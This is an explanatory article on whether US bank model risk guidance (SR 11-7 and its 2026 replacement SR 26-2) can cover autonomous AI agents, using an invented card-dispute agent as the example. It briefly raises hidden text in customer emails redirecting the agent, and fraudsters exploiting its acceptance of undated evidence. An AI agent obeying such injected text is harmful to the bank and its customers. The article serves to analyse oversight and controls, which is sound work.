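# Can bank model risk management rules cover autonomous AI agents?

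## What are bank model risk rules, and what is an AI agent?

Model risk management (MRM) is the set of policies and checks a bank uses to limit losses from quantitative models that contain errors or that staff misuse. Banks use such models to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, price derivatives, decide how much capital to hold and flag payments that look like money laundering. In April 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), published guidance on how banks should check their models. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. In April 2026, the supervisors replaced it with a shorter text, SR 26-2.

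An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses its own steps toward a goal and carries them out by sending requests to other programs. Depending on what the bank connects it to, it can look up an account, write to a customer or pay out money. The supervisors left agents out of SR 26-2 because the technology is new and changing fast, so a bank that uses one must decide for itself how much of the established model risk management practice to apply.

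### Why banks check their models

Models deliberately leave out detail to be usable. A credit model, for example, reduces a borrower to a few dozen figures. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, identifies two main causes of model risk. A model may be wrong because of bad data, mathematics or code, or a bank may use a sound model for a product or market it wasn't designed for.

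JPMorgan Chase ran into the first problem in 2012, when a trading unit in London lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. That January, nine months after SR 11-7 was issued, the unit had switched to a new model of value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. The switch cut the unit's reported risk roughly in half. A year later, the bank's task force reported that staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which understated volatility. The model did not place the trades, and managers had other warnings, but the lower figure made a growing position appear to fit inside its limit. JPMorgan's model reviewers had approved the new model after a review that the task force found not rigorous enough.

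### The cycle and who does what

The work starts with the developers, who write down what the model is for and choose the data and method. They then test the model on data they did not use to build it, and on extreme inputs to find where it fails.

The next step is validation, which assesses whether the model performs as expected and where its limits lie. It has the same three parts in the 2011 and 2026 texts. Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data (conceptual soundness), compare its outputs with what happened (outcomes analysis), and check that it still performs well once in use (ongoing monitoring). For a value-at-risk model, outcomes analysis includes counting the days on which the real loss exceeded the forecast. If that should happen on one day in a hundred but happens on ten in a hundred, something is wrong with the model or the market has changed.

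Banks normally validate a model before first using it. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), a bank with an urgent business need may use the model earlier if it warns the people who rely on it and considers limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank can also approve a model with conditions or reject it. In 2011 the agencies wrote that a bank should reject a model whose faults are too severe to fix within its design.

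Once the model is running, staff watch for drift as products, customers and markets change. They also record overrides, cases in which someone sets aside the model's output. The Federal Reserve and OCC regarded frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that it needed rebuilding. Under SR 11-7, a bank was to review each model at least once a year. SR 26-2 has no fixed interval, and the timing depends on the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes. Validators have traditionally reviewed a model again after a material change.

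The model owner, usually a manager in the business unit that uses the model, is responsible for its performance and for getting it validated. The validators should have no stake in whether the model passes. They need the expertise to find its faults and enough standing in the bank to get it changed, a combination that supervisors call effective challenge. Internal auditors don't repeat this work, but check whether the owners and validators did it competently and on time, and whether the bank's inventory of its models is complete.

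The supervisors have since relaxed their position on independence. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), which compares the two texts, treats this as a notable shift. The 2011 guidance covered reporting lines, pay and the explicit authority to challenge developers. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". JPMorgan's experience gives this some support, since a separate review group examined the faulty model and approved it.

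### What guidance can and cannot do

Which federal agency examines a bank depends on its charter. The OCC supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examines the state-chartered banks that have not joined. State authorities also supervise state-chartered banks. The FDIC adopted SR 11-7 only in 2017, but all three agencies issued SR 26-2 together. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

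SR 26-2 is guidance, which describes what an agency considers good practice but does not bind banks as statutes and regulations do. In a statement in the Federal Register (2021) that binds its own Board, the Federal Reserve said that guidance does not have the force of law. It also said that examiners will not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, though they may cite it as an example of sound conduct. One commenter on the draft rule had objected that it may be hard in practice to tell criticism "on the basis of" guidance from criticism that makes "reference" to it. The Board rejected the objection, but the history of SR 11-7 gives it some weight. Banks spent heavily on validation cycles and paperwork under SR 11-7 even though it was not binding. According to Orrick, industry feedback and the OCC's own commentary suggested that it was more prescriptive in practice than the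 agencies intended.

In a footnote to SR 26-2, the agencies kept their power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. That phrase comes from the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which lets an agency order a bank to stop such a practice. No regulation defined it until 2026, when the OCC and FDIC issued a joint rule, which the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarises. Under the rule, which took effect on 2 November, a practice is unsafe or unsound if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and either has materially harmed the bank's finances or is likely to do so if it continues. A practice that departs from those standards also counts if it is likely to cause a material loss to the deposit insurance fund.

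Suppose a bank never validated the model it uses to price a large loan book. SR 26-2 sets no requirements, so the omission does not violate it. If the omission departs from prudent practice and will probably cost the bank a material part of its earnings or capital, the OCC can issue an order. If such harm is not probable but "could reasonably be expected", examiners can issue a Matter Requiring Attention, a formal finding of a problem that the bank must correct and report to its board. For less serious concerns, they can make a supervisory observation, which the bank may decline to act on. Damage to reputation counts only if it affects the bank's finances. A violation of banking law can justify a Matter Requiring Attention regardless of the size of the loss.

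The Federal Reserve did not join the rule. According to *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the Fed has adopted comparable standards through guidance, which it can withdraw more easily than a regulation. SR 26-2 may keep some force indirectly, because an examiner who has to show that a bank departed from "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" has to establish what those standards are, and the agencies' own guidance is an obvious place to look.

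### How an agent works

An agent is built around a foundation model, a general-purpose language model that the bank usually obtains from an outside vendor. The model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot access a bank account by itself. A surrounding program gives it that access, and the two work in a loop.

The bank first gives the model a goal, instructions and a list of tools. The list specifies the databases, payment systems and email services the model may send requests to, and the form each request must take. The model then produces a plan, or just a first step, usually as a tool call such as a request for a customer's recent transactions. The surrounding program runs the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next step. This record serves as the agent's memory of the case, and some agents also keep notes from earlier cases. Some tool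 calls only fetch information, while others take actions such as making a payment or sending a letter. The loop runs until the model outputs a message that the goal has been reached, the program hits a preset limit, or the case goes to a person. The full sequence of steps is called the agent's trajectory. Nobody writes it in advance, and it can differ between two runs on the same case.

Agents built on 2026 models can write and run software, search records, correspond with people and make payments if they have the tools and permissions. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) define agentic systems as AI models that take consequential actions "rather than only emitting predictions". They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board but write in a personal capacity. Their study is mathematical and uses illustrative numbers. Its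 examples are groups of agents that automate coding, sort patients by urgency and work in finance.

A credit scoring model takes a fixed set of inputs about an applicant and returns a number. A loan officer then weighs that number, or a rule approves everyone above a cut-off the bank chose beforehand. A wrong score does no harm until this second step. Supervisors had this arrangement in mind in both texts, which describe model risk as arising from decisions people make based on a model's output. With an agent, the second step can disappear, because the model's output is itself the request that moves the money.

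Nagaraj and Lee carry the comparison into the arithmetic. Banks compute the expected loss on a loan as

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default.

For an agent, the two researchers substitute

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity of the harm × blast radius,

where the blast radius is how far the damage can reach. The formulas match term for term, but the remedies differ. A bank holds capital against bad loans. In Nagaraj and Lee's scheme, containment takes the place of capital, so that the quantity a bank has to get right is the set of limits on what the agent can do.

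### An invented example: the card-dispute agent

A hypothetical bank uses an agent to settle card disputes, in which customers contest charges. The agent handles 2,000 disputes a day and takes about 20 steps on each. It reads transaction records, checks the bank's dispute policy and writes to the customer. It can refund up to $500 without approval.

For example, a customer might contest a $180 hotel charge and say that the hotel accepted a cancellation. The agent retrieves the charge, then searches the account for an earlier refund from the same hotel and finds none. It looks up the policy on cancelled bookings, which requires written evidence, and emails the customer to ask for the hotel's confirmation. The customer sends a screenshot with no date on it. The agent could now ask again, refuse the claim, pay it, or check the policy for a rule on undated evidence. It pays, writes to the customer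 and closes the case.

In the same dispute, a conventional model might, for instance, have estimated the probability that the claim is fraudulent, and a clerk would have handled the rest of the case. Here the agent makes the clerk's judgements itself, at different steps of the trajectory. It accepted an undated screenshot, for example, and decided not to check how often this customer disputes charges. At 20 steps a case, the agent takes about 40,000 steps a day, and any of them may involve such a judgement.

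The limits on the agent also give a rough measure of the damage it could do. If every case ended in one refund of the largest permitted size, the bank would pay out $1 million in a day. It could recover some of that, but not money that a fraudster had already withdrawn, and it could not unsend a letter that wrongly told an honest customer the claim had failed. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, for irreversible harm like this, detecting the error afterwards cannot substitute for preventing it. Their proof assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible action, so it does not apply to a bank whose staff approve each payment before it goes out. In the invented bank, nobody approves refunds of $500 or less, and nobody reads the letters before they are sent. The refund cap limits the loss from a bad payment, but there is no comparable limit on the harm from a bad letter.

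## Is an agent a "model" under the definitions?

The card-dispute agent would go through this cycle of validation and challenge only if the bank classed it as a model, and a bank could save work by deciding that the agent was not one. The OCC wrote in its handbook for examiners, *Model Risk Management* (2021), that risk management for quantitative tools outside the definition "may be significantly less robust" than for models.

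### What changed between 2011 and 2026

In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC defined a model as a quantitative method that uses theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They described three components, which supply the data and assumptions, turn them into estimates, and report the estimates as information the business can use. The inputs could be words or expert judgement, "provided that the output is quantitative in nature".

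That wording was so broad that a spreadsheet multiplying a loan balance by an assumed loss rate of 2% arguably qualified as a model, because it applies a financial assumption to data and produces an estimate. In *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks could read the definition to cover a wide range of quantitative tools. In 2021 the agencies indicated that two kinds of tools were not models, but only among systems that banks use against money laundering. These were simple stand-alone tools that flag payments on a single factor, and systems that add up cash transactions for the reports banks must file on large cash dealings.

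In April 2026, the agencies narrowed the definition for models of every kind.

| Element | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "quantitative method, system, or approach" | the same, but "complex" |
| What it applies | statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions | statistical, economic or financial theories |
| What goes in | input data, including qualitative inputs and expert judgement | input data |
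| What comes out | quantitative estimates | quantitative estimates |
| What the agencies exclude | approaches whose output is not quantitative | simple arithmetic; deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind it; generative and agentic AI, in a footnote |

The 2% spreadsheet now counts as simple arithmetic, so it is no longer a model. Sullivan & Cromwell reads the change as an attempt to reduce the number of systems under the guidance and to settle banks' doubts about which tools count as models.

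The exclusion of rule-based software applies only where no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins the software's "design or use". For example, a program that declines every card payment above $3,000 from a new device follows a fixed rule. But if the bank's analysts derived the $3,000 from a statistical study of fraud losses, the program may still be a model, or at least part of one.

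### The agent against each element

The agent easily meets the new complexity requirement. Its foundation model has billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the definition sets no threshold for complexity.

The agent also applies statistical theory, at least in its method. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. For each candidate token *i*, the network computes a score *z*, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities:

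p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [sum over all candidates j of exp(z(j))].

The program usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. With only two candidate tokens, the formula would reduce to the logistic function, which many banks use to turn a credit applicant's characteristics into a probability of default. Initial training also resembles fitting a credit scorecard, since in both cases developers look for the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

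The agent may apply statistical theory in the required sense even though it contains no theory of card disputes. A credit analyst who puts past arrears into a scorecard has a reason to think that they predict default, whereas the agent's language model learned from a vast collection of text that mostly had nothing to do with banking. But a neural network that scores payments for fraud may have no explicit theory of fraud either, and the agencies say that SR 26-2 applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. If that network applies statistical theory in the required sense, so does the agent.

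The transaction records, policy documents and customer emails are input data. Under the 2011 wording, it would not have mattered that many of them are prose. Unusually, the agent selects them itself. A scorecard uses the same dozen inputs for every applicant, so a validator can check each one. In the hotel dispute, the agent searched for an earlier refund but did not look up how often the customer contests charges, and in the next case it might do the reverse. Neither definition requires a fixed list of inputs, but the usual method of checking inputs depends on one.

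An agent's processing is harder to define. According to *Recursive Governance* (2026), a paper on how risk spreads through systems of agents, an agent does not produce a single output from a fixed transformation. Its steps can vary from run to run, and the computation extends beyond the foundation model to the documents, tools and program around it.

Randomness alone does not disqualify the dispute agent as a model. Banks price some derivatives by Monte Carlo simulation, which generates thousands of random market paths and averages the results, and these simulations are undoubtedly models. Averaging makes the price stable, however, while the dispute agent follows one random path and acts on it. Having many components does not disqualify the agent either, because the definition covers a "system, or approach" as well as a method. The bank could treat the whole system as the model, but it would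 then have to count a new refund policy or a rewritten instruction as a model change, even if the foundation model stayed the same.

### Are its outputs quantitative estimates?

The strongest argument that an agent is a model is that its outputs come from computed probabilities. Before the agent sends a refund request, its language model computes a probability for every token in the request and generates the text from those probabilities. The OCC's 2021 handbook supports this reading because it describes a model as producing "quantitative estimates, forecasted outcomes, or predictions", and a language model predicts the next token.

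The agent's main choices also look like classification, which banks have long handled with models. A validator could treat its response to the undated screenshot as a choice among a few labels, such as "pay" or "refuse", and compare its choices with those of experienced clerks. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes language models with a bounded output, such as a classification, from those that write new text. The dispute agent does both, choosing among a few actions and then writing the customer a letter. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who work at Wells Fargo but give their own views, apply the SR 11-7 framework to generative systems and propose extra tests for each part of validation, including checks for invented facts and offensive language.

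Sometimes the agent produces a figure of its own. If the hotel had accepted the cancellation of one of the two nights, the agent might refund $90 of the $180, an amount it would have worked out from the evidence, much as a valuation model does.

The argument that an agent is not a model under the definitions starts with what the probabilities measure. If a language model gives a probability of 0.6 to the tokens that begin a refund request, there is a 60% chance that it will write a refund request next, not a 60% chance that the customer's claim is genuine. Developers also usually train language models further to produce answers that people or automated checks rate highly, and after that the probabilities no longer estimate even how ordinary text tends to continue. The program normally discards the probabilities once it has drawn its token, so the bank receives only a letter and a payment.

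SR 11-7's proviso concerned the output, so using quantities internally was not enough to make a system a model. Otherwise, a spellchecker that ranks possible corrections by probability would be a model too. The OCC wrote cautiously in 2021 that "some AI may meet the definition" and that AI outputs "are not always quantitative in nature".

Under the 2011 wording, the stronger argument is that the agent as a whole is not a model. An estimate is a figure for something whose actual value may turn out to be different, such as next year's losses, and outcomes analysis depends on comparing the two. A $180 refund copied from a transaction record is not an estimate. The $90 refund might count as one, but it would be odd for the guidance to cover the agent only on days when it calculates part-refunds. A bank could avoid the problem by asking the language model for a fraud probability and having a clerk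 or a rule do the rest, but it would then have a conventional model instead of an agent.

The footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI is weak evidence that these systems do meet the definition. In it, the agencies call them "generative AI and agentic AI models" and exclude them because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies do not say that such systems fail the definition, and if they were sure of that, they would hardly have needed the exclusion. But drafters often exclude things just to avoid doubt, and "models" is the usual industry term for these systems.

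The Federal Reserve and OCC intended approaches that fall outside the definition of a model to be controlled too. In a footnote to SR 11-7, they wrote that more qualitative approaches "should also be subject to a rigorous control process", though they did not describe one. Much of the argument over whether an agent is a model does not arise in the UK and Canada, because supervisors' definitions there do not require numerical output.

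### Who makes the decision?

The US agencies could settle whether an agent's outputs fit the definition of a model by deleting the word "quantitative". SR 11-7's description of model risk would still be hard to apply, because it refers to "decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs and reports", and with an agent there may be no separate person making those decisions.

Much of the practical advice in SR 11-7 is for people who make decisions using models. Reports should be clear, because decision makers and modellers often have different backgrounds. They can give a range of estimates under different assumptions to show how far to trust the results. Managers who disagree with a result may question the method behind it, which the Federal Reserve and OCC considered healthy. SR 26-2 keeps a shorter version of this advice, noting that users of a model's output benefit from understanding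 its limits and supplementing it with other analysis.

In the hotel dispute, nobody could take this advice, because no clerk read that the evidence was thin before the bank paid. The bank also lost the objections that a user would have raised. SR 11-7 warns that users are less likely to challenge a result that favours them, and the agent makes this bias worse because the customer may be the only person who looks at the result. A customer whose honest claim is refused may well complain, but one who receives an undeserved refund has every reason to keep quiet, so complaints would make the agent look too strict even if it were far too generous.

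The 2026 wording is a little looser. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences that "may result from decisions made based on model output". "May" leaves room for harm that arises in other ways, but "financial" narrows the definition. In 2011, the agencies also listed damage to a bank's reputation, a risk the Federal Reserve dropped from its examinations in June 2025. A letter that wrongly refuses an honest customer may cost the bank almost nothing, so it barely counts as model risk under the new text.

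Banks might object that automated decisions are nothing new. A fraud model can block a card payment in a fraction of a second with no clerk involved, and the OCC's handbook listed trading algorithms among banks' existing uses of AI. As with credit scores, however, a person has usually set the cut-off in advance. Suppose that paying a fraudulent $180 claim costs the bank $180, while refusing an honest one costs it $60 in complaints and lost business. If *p* is the probability of fraud, refusing is cheaper when

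p × 180 > (1 − p) × 60,

which means when p is above 0.25. The bank can set the cut-off there, record who approved it and raise it if too many honest customers suffer. The probability comes from the model and the cut-off from the bank, so a validator can examine each separately.

The dispute agent has no such number. Its training and the wording of its instructions determine how it balances the risk of paying a fraudulent claim against the risk of annoying an honest customer. Nobody at the bank chose that balance, and nobody can look it up. The $500 cap does not help determine whether a refund is right.

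Another way to make the definition fit is to count the manager's earlier decision to let the agent handle disputes, presumably made after seeing test results. Any harm follows from that decision. Nagaraj and Lee start from a similar idea, describing an institution that delegates a consequential decision to a model and bears the cost of its errors. They also keep the traditional principle that a model deserves deeper scrutiny when its output drives large, irreversible decisions than when it gives advice that staff can easily override.

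The agent fits the definition under this reading, but at 2,000 disputes a day, a single approval would cover about 730,000 decisions a year. The manager would know the agent's average performance in tests but would not know about the undated screenshot. The bank would have to apply all the safeguards that SR 11-7 placed around each use of a model when the manager approves the agent, or build them into the agent's permissions and monitoring.

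### Technique and authority to act

The OCC came close to conceding the point in November 2026, in a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. The OCC suggests that banks may classify a system by the possible consequences of failure, the agency they give it and the degree of human oversight, more than by its technical sophistication. For example, "a simple rules-based agent authorized to initiate transactions" could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

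The definition of a model does not depend on how much money a system can pay out. Suppose the invented bank replaced its agent with ten lines of deterministic code that refund every disputed charge of $500 or less. SR 26-2 expressly excludes such code if it has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Yet the code could pay out the same maximum of $1 million a day as the language-model agent, because it has the same access to the payment system. A language model that drafts replies for clerks to edit can pay out nothing, but without the footnote on generative AI it would fit the definition better than the code, since it is complex and applies statistical theory.

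Simple software with authority to trade has already done this kind of damage. A faulty software update left old code active on one of the US broker Knight Capital's servers. On 1 August 2012, the system sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. No statistical estimate was wrong, so validating Knight's pricing models would not have revealed the fault.

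The definition is still defensible, because deterministic code and statistical models go wrong in different ways and need different checks. Engineers can test code against its specification and control who releases it. A statistical model can match its specification exactly and still give misleading results, because the world has changed or the data were unrepresentative, so it needs outcomes analysis and monitoring. Sorting tools by technique is a sensible way to decide which checks to run but a poor way to decide how much control a tool needs, and using one label for both purposes causes problems. The dispute agent needs both kinds of checks, since its judgements can be statistically wrong and the program around it can fail like any other software.

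Even if the agencies counted agents as models, a bank might not give its card-dispute agent much attention. Under SR 26-2, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, which a bank can measure by portfolio size. The agencies generally regard models used for regulatory requirements or financial risk exposures as riskier. Card disputes are a small line of business, and handling them serves neither purpose directly, so a large bank could reasonably rate the agent immaterial. The guidance suggests that for immaterial models it may be enough to identify them, monitor their performance and watch for conditions that would make them material. That might work for a model that produces a monthly forecast, but if an agent sends money and letters all day, the bank would also want to know what it can access.

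### Where SR 11-7 holds and where it strains

Risk managers anticipated much of this. Krishan Sharma, who leads model risk work at Citigroup, set out the argument in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* (Sharma, 2026). The article, written for the Global Association of Risk Professionals, appeared on 27 February, seven weeks before SR 26-2 replaced the guidance it discusses.

Sharma thinks that SR 11-7's principles of governance, independent validation and effective challenge remain sound, and that a bank that treats AI systems as ordinary software risks missing biased outputs and unstable behaviour. But Sharma also thinks that its definition of a model assumes a bounded purpose, stable parameters and a path to each decision that someone can reconstruct, and "may be too narrow" for systems that keep learning, adapt and start actions themselves.

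Not every agent has all of these properties. The card-dispute agent starts actions, but its foundation model may stay the same for months, until the vendor updates it or the bank changes its instructions. Its parameters are about as stable as a scorecard's. The worry about systems that act therefore applies to all agents, but Sharma's worry about models that change between reviews applies to some much more than to others.

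Sharma identifies three weak points in the supervisors' tools:

- Periodic validation can miss a change in behaviour that happens without any formal redevelopment.
- Many banks depend on the same few AI vendors, so a fault in one vendor's model can hit them all at once.
- SR 11-7 offers little guidance on how much explanation is enough when nobody can follow a model's inner workings.

Sharma proposed refining SR 11-7, arguing that abandoning it could create "a regulatory vacuum". For agents, the agencies did something closer to abandoning it, although they left banks' general risk management duties in place.

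In March 2026, Sharma took a firmer position on classification. The Risk.net opinion piece *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* quotes a journal paper's recommendation that banks formally class generative AI systems and the applications built on them as models, and validate them before use. An unnamed head of AI at a large global bank rejects the idea, saying "You cannot validate a foundation model." Most banks had avoided the question by classing AI assistants as productivity tools. Sharma accepts that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense, but argues that classing generative AI as a model forces a bank to look for invented facts and opaque reasoning.

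*A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* offers some evidence that a bank can measure a system's error rate even if its output is text rather than a quantitative estimate. In a pilot on 100 excerpts from public financial risk documents, structured controls cut the rate of invented content from 14.2% to 3.1%. The pilot used an old version of GPT-4, frozen so that it would not change during the test. The system also worked on documents without taking any action, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that pays customers.

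Paul Merrison of the software company Tetrate drew the opposite lesson from the April text in *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), a post for FINOS, an open-source group in the financial industry. Merrison had twice written on the assumption that SR 11-7 covered generative AI, but now thinks the gap was "too wide to bridge by interpretation" and that the regulators have in effect agreed. The agencies did not go that far, since they mention only novelty and rapid change in their footnote.

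Merrison makes a stronger point about a practical consequence. Without a supervisory definition to rely on, each bank has to decide for itself where the model begins and ends, and write that into its contracts, board reports and validation documents. The same vendor's foundation model might power both the dispute agent and a tool that drafts internal memos. A bank that classed only the foundation model as a model would give both tools a single entry and risk rating, even though only the dispute agent can send a customer $500.

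## What applies to agents in US banks now?

No federal banking agency has issued guidance on how to validate an AI agent, however a bank defines the agent's boundaries. The bank still has legal duties to its customers and a general duty to operate safely. Since November 2026, examiners of nationally chartered banks have also had a list of sixteen subjects to consider when they review a bank's AI. The agencies left room for this arrangement in a four-sentence footnote in SR 26-2.

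### Footnote 3

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC exclude generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing fast. They write that a bank should rely on its own risk management and governance to choose controls for any tool, process or system that SR 26-2 does not cover. The principles still apply to traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI.

The third sentence matters most for a bank with an agent. It covers more than AI, since the ten lines of refund code and the 2% spreadsheet also fall outside SR 26-2 and a bank is to choose controls for them in the same way. It is also circular, because the bank's existing practices determine which practices are appropriate. A large bank with an operational risk team and a committee that approves new products has existing practices to apply, but a bank that bought its first agent last month, and whose only AI policy covers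 staff use of chatbots, gets very little guidance from it.

The agencies do not define "agentic", and the boundary is awkward when a bank combines systems. Suppose the dispute agent can consult the bank's fraud model, a neural network that estimates a 31% chance that the hotel claim is fraudulent. SR 26-2 covers the fraud model, so validators check whether about 31% of claims with that score turn out to be fraudulent. The bank's old rule would have refused the claim because its score was above the 25% cut-off. The agent does not have to follow the score and can pay the claim anyway, and SR 26-2 does not cover that decision.

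The OCC also withdrew its 2021 handbook for examiners in its April bulletin on SR 26-2, along with older papers on credit scoring and anti-money-laundering models. A sentence in the handbook had tied the controls on an AI system to the risk of what the system did, whether or not the bank classed it as a model. That would have covered the dispute agent without any argument over quantitative estimates.

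The agencies presented the exclusion as provisional. According to the OCC, they planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk management and on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request invites public comments, which an agency may or may not use to write guidance. The law firm Davis Polk took the exclusion to mean that principles for AI will follow in future guidance, which is more than the agencies promised. The agencies had already asked the public about financial firms' use of AI in March 2021, and five years later they had not issued joint guidance on it based on the answers. In late September 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), a report in the trade newspaper American Banker, still described the federal agencies as having spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

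### The rules that reach the agent anyway

SR 26-2 excludes agents. It also generally doesn't cover banks with $30 billion or less in total assets, which can use practices that suit their size. It does cover smaller banks that rely on many complex models or do business beyond traditional community banking.

The threshold makes sense for models that banks build themselves, but less sense for agents. A bank with $5 billion in assets rarely employs people to write its own derivatives models, but it can rent the same foundation model as the largest bank in the country and give it the same power to pay refunds, with fewer people to watch it.

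In SR 26-2, the agencies also state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", which narrows the difference between systems the guidance covers and those it excludes. A bank that never validates a pricing model is as safe from criticism on that ground alone as a bank that never validates an agent. But the exclusion leaves banks and examiners without a common description of good practice for agents, which both need equally.

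Agencies can act against a bank's unsafe or unsound use of an agent even if the agent is not a model. They word the exception for unsafe or unsound practices as covering those that stem from "insufficient management of model risk", but their power to act comes from the Federal Deposit Insurance Act and does not depend on whether a model is involved. An agency can stop a bank from running an agent recklessly just as it can stop reckless lending. Such a case is hard to prove, because the OCC and FDIC must now show both material harm, actual or likely, and a departure from prudent standards. Decades of validation practice supply those standards for a pricing model, but nobody has yet agreed on any for an agent that pays refunds.

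Material harm is also hard to show for an agent of this size. Suppose the invented bank has $40 billion in assets and $4 billion in capital, and earns $400 million a year. Suppose too that the agent wrongly pays 5% of its 2,000 daily disputes, at an average of $150 each. The loss is

2,000 × 0.05 × $150 = $15,000 a day,

or about $5.5 million a year. That is 1.4% of the bank's earnings and 0.14% of its capital. An examiner who discovered that the bank had never tested the agent would struggle to call the likely harm material, and might be left with a non-binding supervisory observation.

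The refusals differ because customers have legal rights in a dispute. Under Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, a credit card issuer that receives a written notice of a billing error generally has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve it. The issuer must investigate reasonably before rejecting the claim, then explain its reasons to the customer. Regulation E sets shorter deadlines for debit cards.

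If the agent refused the $180 hotel claim after one look at an undated screenshot, without contacting the hotel, the bank might not have investigated reasonably. If so, the refusal would violate the law, which is enough for a Matter Requiring Attention. The refusal letter may therefore be the bank's greatest legal exposure from the agent, even though it barely counts as model risk.

By statute, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has the main job of examining banks with more than $10 billion in assets for compliance with these two regulations. At the $40 billion bank, the Bureau therefore reviews the agent's refusal letters, while a different agency examines whether the agent is safe.

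### The OCC's examiner framework

The OCC published its framework for examiners on 4 November 2026, with a short covering bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). AI researchers usually use that term for a system far more capable than people, but the OCC took it from an executive order published in October and uses it for everything it used to call artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots. The OCC relies on a definition of artificial intelligence in federal law that covers machine-based systems which make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The dispute agent fits this definition because it makes decisions, whether or not a refund counts as a quantitative estimate.

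The OCC's framework is for examiners. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it and says that it creates no enforceable standards, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, repeats the disclaimer but adds that the text gives insight into what examiners may consider. Banks will surely read it that way, and their compliance officers will prepare a folder on each subject an examiner may raise, much as banks did under SR 11-7.

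The OCC divides the subject into sixteen components under six "pillars". Two components, human controls and cybersecurity, each appear under two pillars. The questions in the last column below are illustrations for the invented bank and do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | Components | A question about the dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | defined purpose and permitted use | Can it pay anyone other than the cardholder? |
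| Risk | risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens to a customer whose honest claim it refuses? |
| Control | cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management; human controls, meaning a person who approves actions (in the loop) or monitors them (on the loop) | Could text hidden in a customer's email change what it does? |
| Oversight | governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which manager answers for its refunds? |
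| Resilience | operational resilience; cybersecurity | Who can switch it off at night, and who settles the disputes after that? |
| Assurance | testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Can an auditor find out why it paid the hotel claim? |

Several of these have no counterpart in SR 26-2. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, under the first component a bank may record what an agent is designed to do and not to do, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may access, what actions it may take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The list of things the agent is not for needs the most care. If the refund tool accepts any account number, the agent can send money to a stranger. Limiting the tool to the cardholder's account protects against this better than forbidding it in the agent's instructions.

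The OCC has bank examiners consider, under operational resilience, outside agents that deal with a bank through its own channels. A customer may soon have software that spots doubtful charges and files disputes without being asked. If so, the hypothetical bank can't assume it will keep receiving 2,000 disputes a day.

For performance monitoring, the OCC separates average performance from rare events that could cause material harm. Suppose fraudsters learn that the agent in the example accepts undated screenshots, and they file 300 false claims in a weekend. The bank could lose $150,000, but over a month of 60,000 disputes those claims would lower the agent's accuracy by only half a percentage point, which might not trigger any alarm. A daily count of undated evidence would show the attack right away.

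The fraud is plausible, since a convincing hotel email now takes a few seconds to fake. In its spring survey of risks in the banking system, the OCC warned that AI makes fraud faster and puts it within reach of more people (Law360, *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, 2026).

### Which tier does the dispute agent belong in?

The OCC's framework ends with an illustrative method for sorting AI systems into risk tiers. The method generally puts consequences, delegated agency and human oversight ahead of technical sophistication. Morrison Foerster lists more detailed factors for a bank to assess, including whether an action can be undone, how customers are affected, how sensitive the data is, what the agent is permitted to do and how it connects to other systems.

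Under these criteria, the dispute agent is very different from the memo-drafting tool, even though both run on the same foundation model, because an employee can delete a bad draft before anyone acts on it.

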